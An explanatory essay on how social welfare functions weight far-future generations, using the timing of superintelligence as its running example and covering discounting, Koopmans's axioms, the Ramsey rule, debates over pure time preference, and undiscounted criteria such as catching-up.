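# Weighting far-future outcomes of advanced AI in social welfare functions

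## What a social welfare function does with the far future

A social welfare function is a rule that assigns each possible future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, and economists now use these functions to compare anything from income distributions to climate policies. When a policy's effects last for centuries, whoever writes the function must decide how much weight to give the welfare of people who do not yet exist relative to that of people alive now.

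Advanced AI raises the question because people must choose how fast to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and he wants a pause as soon as possible. The two disagree largely about facts, such as how long the safety problems will take to solve. Even if they agreed on every fact, they would still need to know how much the living should give up through a delay for the sake of those who come later.

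In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) analyzes when to launch superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything), counting only the effects on people alive now. He puts their remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If success brought only 60 years, the same formula would put the limit at about 33%. Bostrom leaves the "impersonal" analysis, which would include later generations, to future work, though he cites his earlier result that very long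 delays can be best on that view if they lower the risk.

Suppose the choice is between launching this year and launching next year. By Bostrom's count, 170,000 people die every day, so waiting a year would deprive some 62 million people, a little under 1% of everyone alive, of their chance at the long life. For the living as a group, waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of annihilation by nearly one percentage point. Toby Ord remarks in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that most species in humanity's position could look forward to about 10,000 more centuries. If later generations get full weight, a year's delay loses at most about one of those million years, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than roughly one in a million. Counting later generations thus lowers the threshold by a factor of several thousand. Neither author makes this comparison,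 but it follows from their figures if life after the launch stays equally good throughout and the delay does not change the date at which humanity ends.

### Futures as lists of numbers

To assign a number to a future, economists first represent it as a utility stream, a list of each generation's utility in order of time. A generation is everyone alive in one period, which may be a year or thirty years depending on the model, and its utility is its welfare written as a single number. For example, the stream (3, 7) describes a world of two generations, the first with utility 3 and the second with utility 7.

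*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) defines a social welfare function formally. Let Y be the set of utility levels that a generation can reach. A stream is an endless list x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) with every entry from Y, and a social welfare function W assigns one real number to each stream. For finite lists, the sum of the entries is a social welfare function, and so is the smallest entry.

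*Sustainable intergenerational preferences* (Asheim 2008) separates three problems: saying what makes one person's life go well, combining the people of one generation into a single figure, and combining the generations. The functions discussed here solve the third and assume answers to the first two. If the figure for a generation is an average, a generation at 5 might consist of people who are all at 5, or of one half at 9 and the other half at 1. If AI made its owners very rich and left everyone else behind, a stream of these averages would not show the inequality.

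### Three basic conditions

There are endlessly many functions of this kind, so theorists state conditions that a good one should meet and look at which functions remain.

Anonymity requires that swapping the welfare levels of two generations leave a future equally good, so a social welfare function must give the lists (3, 7) and (7, 3) the same value. A function that adds utilities but counts the second generation at half weight violates this condition, because it gives the first list 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 and the second 7 + 1.5 = 8.5. The reasoning behind anonymity is that nobody chooses when to be born, though economists and philosophers have long disputed whether being born later can by itself weaken a person's claim. Repeated swaps can rearrange any finite number of generations. Dubey and Laguzzi call this finite anonymity to distinguish it from strong anonymity, which also covers rearrangements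 of infinitely many.

Meeting this condition alone is no achievement. A function that gives every stream the same value satisfies it, as *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) notes, and tells a planner nothing. Strong Pareto rules that function out. It is the condition that a future is better if some generation gains and none loses, so (3, 8) must beat (3, 7). Picking the smallest entry fails here, because both lists score 3. (There is a milder version, weak Pareto, under which a future must come out better only when every generation gains, as in the step from (3, 7) to (4, 8). The smallest-entry rule passes that.)

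Anonymity and strong Pareto together rank some outcomes that neither can rank alone. For example, they rank (8, 3) above (3, 7), even though the second generation gets 3 instead of 7. By anonymity, (8, 3) is exactly as good as (3, 8), and by strong Pareto, (3, 8) is better than (3, 7). But according to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), when the list of generations is infinite, no numerical function satisfies both conditions if utility can take at least two values.

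Under the Pigou-Dalton condition, moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off generation is an improvement if it does not reverse their order, so (4, 6) is better than (3, 7). The condition only compares two lists, and does not assume that welfare can actually be moved between generations. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) describes the transfers it favours as "non-leaky and non-rank-switching". The condition does not cover a step from (3, 7) to (4, 5.5), because that step loses half a unit of welfare. The other two conditions do not cover it either, so people who accept all three can still disagree about it.

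Plain addition fails Pigou-Dalton because it gives (3, 7) and (4, 6) the same total, 10. Adding square roots satisfies it, giving 4.38 for the first list and 4.45 for the second. The condition is about welfare rather than money. Most people accept that a thousand dollars does more good for someone poor than for someone rich, and a plain sum of utilities already reflects this. Pigou-Dalton also requires a unit of welfare to count for more when it goes to the worse-off generation.

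### Four factors in the weight of a generation

Ord begins with a curve. Write v(t) for the value of humanity per year at time t, and τ for the time at which humanity ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 (now) to t = τ

The area under the curve equals its average height times its length. If the future lasted 10,000 centuries that were, on average, twice as good as the present one, it would be worth 20,000 times as much as the present century. Ord weights every moment equally. He also evaluates one outcome at a time, so the integral doesn't include the probability that humanity survives to time t.

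Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, build the chance in. For a dynasty, which can be a family line or a whole nation, they add up (1 − h)ᵗ × (1 + n)ᵗ × u(cₜ) over all periods. Here h is the extinction hazard (they write M), n is the population growth rate, and u(cₜ) is the utility that each member gets from consumption in period t. They deliberately leave out any further reason for discounting, including the date itself. Restoring a weight for the date yields a formula that neither work writes out in full but that combines the two:

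V = sum over t of wₜ × Sₜ × Nₜ × uₜ

The time weight wₜ is how much a unit of welfare counts because of its date alone. It is a moral choice, and setting it to 1 at every date treats all moments equally, as Ord does.

The chance of survival, Sₜ, is the probability that anyone is alive at time t. It is an empirical quantity, although policy can change it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. In the formula, a single gamble that kills everyone with probability x multiplies Sₜ by 1 − x in every later period, so small changes in x can matter a great deal.

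Nₜ is the number of beings that count. Of the two calculations about a year's delay, Bostrom's includes only people who are already alive, while the other includes everyone who will ever exist. Nₜ might also include artificial systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) handles this question with one parameter that determines whether consumption by AI counts as welfare or as waste. The last factor, uₜ, is utility per being.

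This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the product. The time weight shrinks by 1% a year, and the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year. There are 8 billion people at utility 5 today and 10 billion at utility 6 in the later years.

| Year | Time weight | Chance of survival | Beings (billions) | Utility per being | Product | Product with time weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
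| In 100 years | 0.37 | 0.90 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 54 |
| In 500 years | 0.007 | 0.61 | 10 | 6 | 0.24 | 36 |

With the discount on time, a year five centuries from now counts for almost nothing compared with the present year. With only the extinction hazard, which is a tenth as large, it keeps about three-fifths of the present year's weight.

Because the formula adds up periods one by one, what a generation contributes cannot depend on how other generations fare. Ord accepts a similar restriction and lists views it excludes, such as the view that the value of the future is the average welfare of all people who will ever live. A function that gives priority to whichever generation is worst off also does not fit the formula, unless the weights change with the whole stream.

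### Discounting money and discounting welfare

An economist who discounts the future at 2% a year may still give future people's welfare full weight, although people often take the rate to mean that future people matter less. Suppose that consumption per person grows by 2% a year, so that in 70 years people consume four times as much as today. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, an extra dollar then adds a quarter as much utility as an extra dollar now. An analyst who therefore values it at 25 cents is discounting money at 2% a year, but still counts an illness that lowers someone's utility by one unit as one unit, whichever year it occurs.

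Ord likewise argues that interest, growth and the falling usefulness of extra money are good reasons to discount monetary benefits, but not value itself. The two kinds of discount can even work in opposite directions. If consumption halved over those 70 years, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to people then as to people now, while a time weight below 1 would still reduce how much the future people's welfare counts. One can infer from Ord's distinction that if AI made later generations very rich, extra money would be nearly worthless to them, but their survival would matter no less.

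### Three futures to compare

Three streams illustrate how welfare functions differ. In each stream, the listed numbers are utilities, all generations are the same size, and every generation is certain to exist.

- Steady: (5, 5, 5, …)
- Sacrifice: (4, 6, 6, …)
- Depletion: (8, 4, 4, …)

Asheim draws similar conflicts between present and future as curves without numbers, with climate change and exhaustible resources in mind. For AI, Sacrifice could stand for a generation that forgoes early benefits so that later ones inherit safer systems, and Depletion for one that takes the benefits quickly and leaves later ones with the harms. The numbers are not forecasts of either case.

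Someone who prefers Sacrifice to Steady can argue that one generation gives up one unit and every later generation gains one, without end. Someone who prefers Steady can answer that the generation making the sacrifice ends up the poorest of all, for the benefit of people who would have been just as well off as itself. Both arguments are reasonable. The choice between Depletion and Steady divides people differently. Under Depletion, the first generation gains three units and no later generation loses more than one, and a defender may add that parents commonly put their own needs ahead of those of remote descendants. But the losses never stop, and they fall on people who had no say. Sacrifice and Depletion have the same lowest level, 4, so anyone who looks only at the worst-off generation needs another reason to choose between them, such as the fact that only one generation lives at that level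 under Sacrifice, while every generation except the first does under Depletion.

### What users of these functions take for granted

Writing welfare over time as (5, 5, 5, …) assumes that it can be measured. Asheim requires a cardinal scale, on which the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. If extinction is possible, the zero point also matters. An empty period adds nothing to the sum, so zero must be the level of welfare at which a period is no better than one with nobody in it.

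The second assumption is that welfare is comparable between beings, which the three conditions require to different degrees. Strong Pareto requires almost no such comparison, because it only considers whether each generation does better or worse than that same generation would have done otherwise. Anonymity requires comparable levels, because swapping a 3 and a 7 makes sense only if 7 means the same in both places. Pigou-Dalton also requires comparable units, because one generation's loss has to equal the other's gain. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no empirical test could establish such comparisons. People make rough ones all the time, and without them no one could say that a famine is worse for its victims than a dull winter is for their grandchildren. These comparisons become much less precise over centuries, because they involve unfamiliar ways of living and perhaps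 unfamiliar kinds of mind.

The third assumption is welfarism, the view that nothing matters in ranking futures except the welfare levels in them. Ord's framework is broader, since his v(t) may include art, knowledge or the natural environment, but he says it still leaves out parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. Suppose people govern themselves in one Steady future, while in another an AI system makes all the important decisions and keeps everyone exactly as well off. A welfarist function has to score the two futures the same. Defenders of welfarism can reply that losing control over one's society is bad for a person, so welfare in the second future is actually below 5. This reply works for people who value self-government as part of a good life, but a utility stream cannot represent the view that self-government would matter even if it made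 no one's life go better.

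## Discounting welfare by date

Economists who evaluate long-term policies usually add up the utilities of all generations and give each generation less weight the later it lives. This function, discounted utilitarianism, sets the time weight in the four-factor formula with a single number, the discount factor β, which lies between 0 and 1. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, write it in a form that makes streams easy to compare:

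W = (1 − β) × (u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + β³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility of the present generation, u₁ that of the next, and so on. The factor (1 − β) rescales the sum so that a constant stream scores its own level, without changing any ranking. Steady (5, 5, 5, …) therefore scores 5 whatever β is. Sacrifice (4, 6, 6, …) scores 4(1 − β) + 6β, and Depletion (8, 4, 4, …) scores 8(1 − β) + 4β.

| Stream | Score at β = 0.6 | Score at β = 0.9 |
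|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 5 |
| Sacrifice | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Depletion | 5.6 | 4.4 |

At β = 0.6, the first generation's windfall under Depletion outweighs the endless loss to every later generation, but at β = 0.9 it does not. Depletion ranks below Sacrifice once β exceeds 2/3, and below Steady once it exceeds 3/4. If a generation lasts 30 years, β = 0.6 corresponds to a rate of pure time preference δ of about 1.7% a year, and β = 0.9 to about 0.35%. Economists have defended rates near both values.

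Under this function, nothing that happens far enough in the future can change a ranking. Suppose utilities always lie between 0 and 10, and someone changes the utilities in Depletion and Steady from the seventh generation onward to favour Steady as much as possible. At β = 0.6, Depletion still ranks higher, because those generations together carry less than 5% of the total weight. Asheim and colleagues use the term "dictatorship of the present" for rankings with this property. A higher β only postpones the cut-off. At β = 0.9, changes after the first 25 generations cannot reverse the ranking of Sacrifice above Steady.

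### Koopmans's axioms

It isn't obvious why the weights on later welfare should shrink at all, or why they should shrink by the same factor at every step. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) assumed neither. He began with a ranking of endless streams of consumption and looked for conditions on that ranking that would imply a preference for earlier satisfaction.

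Continuity requires that a slight change in a stream never make its value jump. A change is slight if its largest effect on any generation is small.

Sensitivity requires that the planner not rank two streams as equal in at least one case where they differ only in the first generation's level. On its own, this only stops a planner from ignoring the first generation altogether. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* overstates the condition's strength when it calls it ethical as well as technical on the grounds that it keeps a planner from starving one generation for tiny gains to all later ones. Discounted utilitarianism satisfies sensitivity, yet at β = 0.9 it approves any loss of less than 9 units to the first generation if every later generation gains 1.

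Separability of present and future requires that if two streams differ only in the first generation, their ranking does not depend on what later generations have. It also requires that if two streams share a first generation, their ranking does not depend on how well off that generation is. To derive the discounted sum, Koopmans needed a stronger version, in which the trade-off between the first two generations does not depend on what later generations have. Asheim and colleagues keep his framework but drop this stronger version.

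Stationarity requires that if two streams begin with the same generation, removing that generation from both and moving everyone else up one place does not change how the streams are ranked. In the HET Website's example, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

Koopmans also assumed that a best and a worst stream exist. None of these conditions mentions a preference for earlier welfare.

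### Why the weights shrink by a constant factor

*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a shorter proof than Koopmans's, starting from the condition that the trade-off between generations 1 and 2 does not depend on later generations.

1. Put the same extra generation in front of two streams. By stationarity their ranking does not change, so the trade-off between generations 2 and 3 does not depend on the others either. Repeating the move gives the same result for 3 and 4, for 4 and 5, and so on.

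2. These pairs overlap. With continuity, that is enough for a theorem that William Gorman published in 1968, which guarantees that the value of a stream is a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, with a separate function for each generation. At this stage the functions might have nothing to do with one another.

3. Now use the extra generation again. It moves everyone back one place, so V₂ scores the generation that V₁ scored before, V₃ takes over from V₂, and the ranking still does not change. Two sums that produce the same ranking can differ only in their unit and their zero point. So V₂ must be β times V₁, V₃ must be β times V₂, and β must be the same number each time. If u stands for V₁, generation t has the value βᵗ⁻¹u(xₜ).

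4. It remains to show that β is below 1. Let R be the value of a stream in which everyone has utility u forever. This stream is one generation at u followed by the same stream one place later, so R = u + βR. If β were 1, u would have to be zero at every level of consumption, and sensitivity would fail. If β were above 1, R = u/(1 − β) would fall as u rises, so making everyone better off forever would make the future worse. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with a condition that a sufficiently remote future does not affect preference much.

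To illustrate the third step, suppose a planner thinks a loss of 6 units to generation 1 is balanced by a gain of 10 units to generation 2. By stationarity, 10 units for generation 3 also balance 6 units for generation 2, which in turn balance 3.6 units for generation 1. The weights for the three generations are therefore 1, 0.6 and 0.36, and the next must be 0.216.

The last step depends on time being endless. If there is a final generation, the equation R = u + βR does not hold, and equal weights cause no problem. The proof therefore shows what a planner has to give up to rank endless streams by a formula of this kind, but it does not show that a later life matters less morally.

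Koopmans's own treatment also had a gap. He hoped to drop the assumption of a best and a worst stream, so that utility could rise without limit, but Bleichrodt and colleagues show that his other conditions still imply that utility has a ceiling. They fix this by ranking only streams whose discounted sum is finite. This restriction could matter for futures with very fast growth. If consumption grows by 10% a year and utility is its square root, utility grows by about 4.9% a year, and the sum is infinite unless δ is higher than that. A planner with δ = 2% could not use the formula to compare two such futures. If utility is instead the logarithm of consumption, the sum is finite for any positive δ, because utility rises by equal steps rather than equal percentages.

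### What a yearly rate does over centuries

A yearly discount rate δ gives welfare t years away a weight of 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ. The last column of the table shows the sum of these weights over an endless future with the same population and utility every year.

| δ | 100 years away | 500 years away | 1,000 years away | Endless future, in present years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1,000 |
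| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 1 in 21,000 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 million | 50 |

The total in the last column is always 1/δ. Let A be the sum of the weights of all years from next year on. Multiplying each weight by 1 + δ gives each year the weight of the year before it, so next year gets weight 1 and the weights of the later years add up to A. Hence (1 + δ)A = 1 + A, and A = 1/δ.

This changes the earlier calculation about delaying superintelligence by a year. With full weight for later generations, the delay was worthwhile if it lowered the risk of annihilation by more than about one in a million, because a million years were at stake. Discounting shrinks those million years to 1/δ years, while the lost year is close to the present and keeps nearly all its weight. The threshold therefore rises to roughly δ itself. At δ = 1% it is one percentage point, about the same as when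 only people already alive count. On these assumptions, a planner who discounts welfare at 1% is hardly more cautious than one who leaves future generations out entirely. (None of the sources draws this comparison. It follows from the formula and Bostrom's and Ord's figures.)

### The Ramsey rule

Most published discount rates are for consumption, not welfare. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* traces the connection between the two to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving, although the formula economists named after him does not appear in Ramsey's paper.

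Suppose that an extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to the utility of someone who already consumes c. The curvature η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and when η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, then t years from now an extra unit does (1 + g)^(−ηt) times as much good as it would today. The date multiplies this by a further (1 + δ)^(−t). The consumption discount rate r is the one rate that has the same effect as both:

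(1 + r)ᵗ = (1 + δ)ᵗ × (1 + g)^(ηt)

Taking the t-th root and ignoring products of small numbers gives the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised growth to 10% a year, and let δ be 0.1% and η be 1. After 50 years people would consume 117 times as much as today, and an extra dollar for one of them would count for less than a cent. With growth of 2%, it would count for 35 cents. But a unit of welfare in 50 years has a weight of 0.95 in both cases, because that weight doesn't depend on the growth rate, so a measure that keeps these people from being killed loses only 5% of its value.

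The best-known dispute about discounting is over which values to use in this same rule. In his 2006 review of climate policy for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, which he based entirely on the chance of human extinction, and used η = 1 with growth of 1.3% a year. This gives r = 1.4%, so a dollar of damage a century from now counts for 25 cents. William Nordhaus, who built one of the leading economic models of climate change, used δ = 1.5% and η = 2. With growth of 2%, his rate is 5.5%, and the same dollar counts for half a cent.

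δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although people often describe their dispute as one about how much future people matter. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, a dollar a century away would count for about 2 cents. For a catastrophe that ends lives, only δ matters, and the two are closer. Stern gives welfare a century away a weight of 0.90, and Nordhaus gives it 0.23.

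Nordhaus chose his parameters so that r would match the return investors get on capital. One defence of this method is that a government that spends on climate policy while ignoring better-paying investments may leave its successors poorer than necessary. However, market returns come from trades among people alive now, which exclude those who will live in the year 2300. Stern and a co-author, Taylor, also attacked a high η. Beard and Kaczmarek quote their reply to an example in which Nordhaus set η at 3. At that value, a dollar does 5³ = 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a wealthy person's resources, so a transfer from the wealthy person to the poorer one would be an improvement even if more than 99% of the money were lost. Anyone who uses such a figure to discount the future should, to be consistent, want enormous redistribution today. Nordhaus could accept that, or he could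 say that η describes saving behaviour rather than a view about justice. But then it is hard to see why the same number should settle what one generation owes another.

### The moral dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey included δ in his equations because a theory of saving has to fit people who discount, but he called discounting "ethically indefensible" and thought it came from a weak imagination. It is less clear that he lived by this view. Beard and Kaczmarek point to a passage elsewhere where he remarks cheerfully that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that its "present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

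Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, thinks the explanation from imagination fits only part of the evidence. People picture their own future pains as milder than present ones, and they often think of their older selves almost as strangers. This would explain why someone gives too little weight to their own old age. But Lloyd's test case involves only strangers. A woman is trapped in a bunker with two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 people of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 people of a different town in seventy years. She can stop only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked said she should save the 5,000, even assuming that life in the two towns is much the same. They have no obvious reason to imagine one group of strangers more vividly than the other.

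Little discounting is needed to reach this answer, since any δ above 0.26% a year makes the 5,000 count for more. Lloyd's informal conversations are weak evidence, but he also discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, which opponents of discounting often cite. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in a century was as bad as a death next year, and 80% preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present one. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would need to save in 100 years to be as good as one that saved 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2%. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, though the latter saves ten more. The survey mostly shows that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. Frederick himself suspected that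 the wording invited people to discount, and that some respondents doubted whether the distant lives would really be saved.

Intuitions cannot settle the matter if date is the wrong kind of reason for discounting welfare. The philosopher Simon Caney compares date with race and gender, since none of them bears on what a person needs or deserves. Lloyd answers that relationships also have no bearing on what a person needs, yet most people accept stronger duties to friends and fellow citizens. He proposes that closeness in time is a relationship too, based on which events people can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town, five days from now, can influence nearly all the same events, including those of the coming seventy years. By the time the missile hits the second town, its people can no longer affect any of those years.

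One objection is that the same reasoning would justify caring less about people far away in space. Lloyd replies that influence cannot travel faster than light, which limits each person's region of possible influence. If two people are in danger at the same moment in different places, their regions overlap with the rescuer's to the same degree, so the duty to save them does not weaken with distance. The geometry works, but it doesn't explain why sharing a region of possible influence should bind people together as friendship does. Lloyd admits that he cannot yet define the degree of overlap exactly, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

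In a 1999 essay, Kenneth Arrow found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but thought that this would require too much of whichever generation has to do the saving, and that people may give some priority to their own lives and those of people near them. For example, suppose that capital earns 4% a year no matter how much people save, and that η is 1. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption should then grow at 4% minus δ, which requires a generation to save (4 − δ)/4 of its income. That is 97.5% at δ = 0.1% and 50% at δ = 2%.

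The usual reply is that the planner should adjust η, the aversion to inequality in consumption, instead of δ, the rate at which welfare is discounted by date. Setting η at 2 while keeping δ at 0.1% also lowers saving to about half of output, because the planner then gives more weight to the savers being poorer than their heirs. This reply fails when the heirs will not be richer. If a generation must make a sacrifice just to ensure that anyone comes after it, growth does not justify a smaller sacrifice, and Arrow's question about how much morality can require of it remains.

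Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, grounds the priority for nearer generations in kinship. A parent may care more about their own child than about a stranger. As Beard and Kaczmarek report, Mogensen applies this to the present generation as a whole: the next generation consists of its children, and later ones are more and more distant relatives. This responds to the objection that kinship gives nobody a reason to favour one set of strangers over another because of their date. Mogensen concedes that what counts on this view is distance "in the family tree", and that it can't fully explain pure time preference. Distance in the family tree could also differ greatly from distance in time. If people came to live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's hypothetical, the person whose welfare is at stake in 500 years might be someone alive today, and kinship would then justify no discount.

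Arrow, Mogensen and Lloyd all discuss what particular people ought to do, and none of them needs to hold that a future is worse because its happiness comes late. Lloyd says so explicitly and uses the distinction to explain away Frederick's 64%, arguing that a death in a century can be just as bad as a death next year and still be less urgent for someone acting now. A social welfare function, however, ranks futures by how good they are. If the weights come from special duties, they depend on who is choosing, and a planner born in 2300 would have to use different ones. Such weights may be acceptable in a rule for government decisions, but they are not a reason to think that W itself should contain a δ above zero.

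Even those who accept discounting have trouble with its consequences over very long periods. With a constant rate, there is always a date after which saving a billion people matters less than saving one person today. At δ = 2% this date is about 1,050 years away, and at 1% about 2,080. Lloyd finds this "extremely implausible" and concludes that the weight of future lives must level off somewhere above zero. This fits his theory, in which the special duty to those near in time fades while a general duty to everyone remains.

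Weights that level off above zero can make a planner's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose the weight on people living t years from the present is 0.2 + 0.8/1.02ᵗ, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0.2. A planner has to choose between saving 100 people at one date and 140 people 25 years later. If the earlier date is 200 years away, both groups have almost the same weight, so the planner prefers to save the 140. When the earlier date arrives, the 100 have weight 1 and the 140 have only 0.69, so the planner prefers to save the 100. This reversal violates stationarity, the axiom that made the weights shrink by a constant factor.

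Lloyd defends the switch with a story about a man who endows a museum for the sake of his wife, an archaeologist. He learns that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. Because his duties will change when he remarries, he has a reason now to restrict the money to the museum, even though he will later have a reason to spend it on cancer research. The story shows that changing duties can be intelligible, but it is less reassuring when applied to governments, because each would have a reason to bind the next, and the next would have a reason to undo the restriction.

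Once weights stop falling at 0.2, a million further years of human life count for more than 200,000 present years, and an endless future has infinite weight. A discount function of Lloyd's kind can therefore favour Town One over Town Two while the remote future still dominates any choice that affects whether humanity survives.

Some writers reject any moral discount but would let policymakers use a practical one. The economist Kayode Adekoya takes this position in an essay for a competition on longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority). He would allow a rate of 1% to 2% to reflect uncertainty, forgone investments and political limits. He would also have policymakers rerun the analysis at a zero rate and give special consideration to any projects whose ranking changes. He wants a rate near zero from the start for existential risks, including those from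 AI.

The check is useful because it would catch a case like Depletion, which ranks ahead at β = 0.6 but far behind as β approaches 1. The practical rate is harder to defend. Forgone investments are a reason to discount money, which the Ramsey rule already covers, and uncertainty belongs in the probabilities of the outcomes. If an official discounts welfare itself at 2% a year, someone 500 years from now counts 1/20,000 as much as someone today, whether the official considers the rate moral or practical.

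### When experts disagree about the rate

In 2018 Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje published a survey of about 200 scholars who had written on discounting. They asked for each part of the Ramsey rule as well as an overall rate. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. For the overall consumption discount rate, r, the median was 2% and the mean about 2.3%, and roughly three-quarters of respondents said they could accept 2%. The experts therefore came close to agreeing on r but disagreed about δ, which makes their answers hard to apply to extinction, where an agreed r is of no help.

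When experts disagree about δ, a planner should average the weights that their rates imply rather than the rates themselves, because the weights multiply welfare directly. Martin Weitzman showed this in 1998 for uncertain interest rates, and the same arithmetic applies to δ. Suppose that half of the experts favour 0.1% and the other half 2%. The average rate, 1.05%, gives welfare 500 years away a weight of 0.005. The two groups' own weights are 0.61 and almost zero, which average 0.30, about 56 times as much. The 2% group contributes less to the average the further ahead one looks, so the single rate that would produce the averaged weight falls towards 0.1%. That rate is 0.65% over 100 years, 0.24% over 500 and 0.17% over 1,000.

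The averaged weights break stationarity, as Lloyd's do. Moral disagreement may also differ from uncertainty about interest rates, because future observations will show whether interest rates were high or low but will not reveal the correct δ.

Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke (2018) ask what a planner who respects people's preferences should do when those people discount at different rates. They require the planner to prefer one policy to another whenever everyone in every generation does, which is an intergenerational version of the Pareto condition. They also require the planner to discount at a constant rate and ignore nobody. They find that, with a long enough horizon, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual.

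In the simplest case, everyone shares a single discount factor b. People alive today give year t the weight bᵗ, people born next year give it bᵗ⁻¹, and so on up to those born in year t, who give it full weight. A planner who adds up all these preferences therefore counts year t many times over. If the planner's own discount factor is B, the weight left for the generation born in year t is Bᵗ⁻¹(B − b), which is positive only if B is greater than b. A planner exactly as impatient as the citizens therefore gives no weight to the preferences of anyone not yet born. The argument assumes that people's impatience about dates long after their death deserves respect, which Ramsey is unlikely to have accepted.

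Governments still have to choose a discount rate. In the United States, the budget office told agencies in its 2003 Circular A-4 to test regulations at 3% and 7%. A revision in November 2023 lowered the standard rate to 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, sets a rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 1 for catastrophic and other unpredictable risks, and 2 for growth. The rate drops in stages after the first 30 years and reaches 1% after 300, on grounds much like Weitzman's. On this schedule, a benefit of one pound 500 years away is worth about 1/5,200 of a pound today, compared with about one thirty-millionth at a constant 3.5%.

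## Giving every generation equal weight

Undiscounted utilitarianism sets every time weight to 1 and adds up the utilities of all generations. If there is a last generation, the sum is finite, and a planner can use it to compare any two futures. The sum then satisfies anonymity, because swapping two generations' utilities leaves the total unchanged, and strong Pareto, because raising any generation's utility increases the total. The table gives the totals for the three running examples if humanity ends after a certain number of generations.

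| Generations | Steady (5, 5, 5, …) | Sacrifice (4, 6, 6, …) | Depletion (8, 4, 4, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 28 | 24 |
| 100 | 500 | 598 | 404 |

Depletion is best if there are only two generations. From five generations on, the order is Sacrifice, Steady, Depletion, however distant the end.

If there is no last generation, all three totals are infinite. The total of (1, 1, 1, …) is also infinite, although everyone in it is far worse off, so the plain sum no longer satisfies strong Pareto. To avoid this problem, Ramsey assumed in 1928 that utility has a highest attainable level, which he called Bliss, and added up how far each generation falls short of it. But this only helps with streams that approach Bliss fast enough for the total shortfall to be finite. If Bliss is 10, the total shortfalls of Steady,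 Sacrifice and Depletion are all infinite.

### Comparing running totals

In 1965 the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing running totals instead. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, states their catching-up criterion as follows. Stream x is at least as good as stream y if there is some generation T* such that

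x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T ≥ y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T for every T ≥ T*

The rows of the table show these running totals. Sacrifice's total equals Steady's at the second generation and exceeds it from the third onward. Steady's total equals Depletion's at the fourth generation and exceeds it from the fifth onward. The criterion therefore ranks Sacrifice first, Steady second and Depletion last, the same order that discounting gives when β exceeds 3/4.

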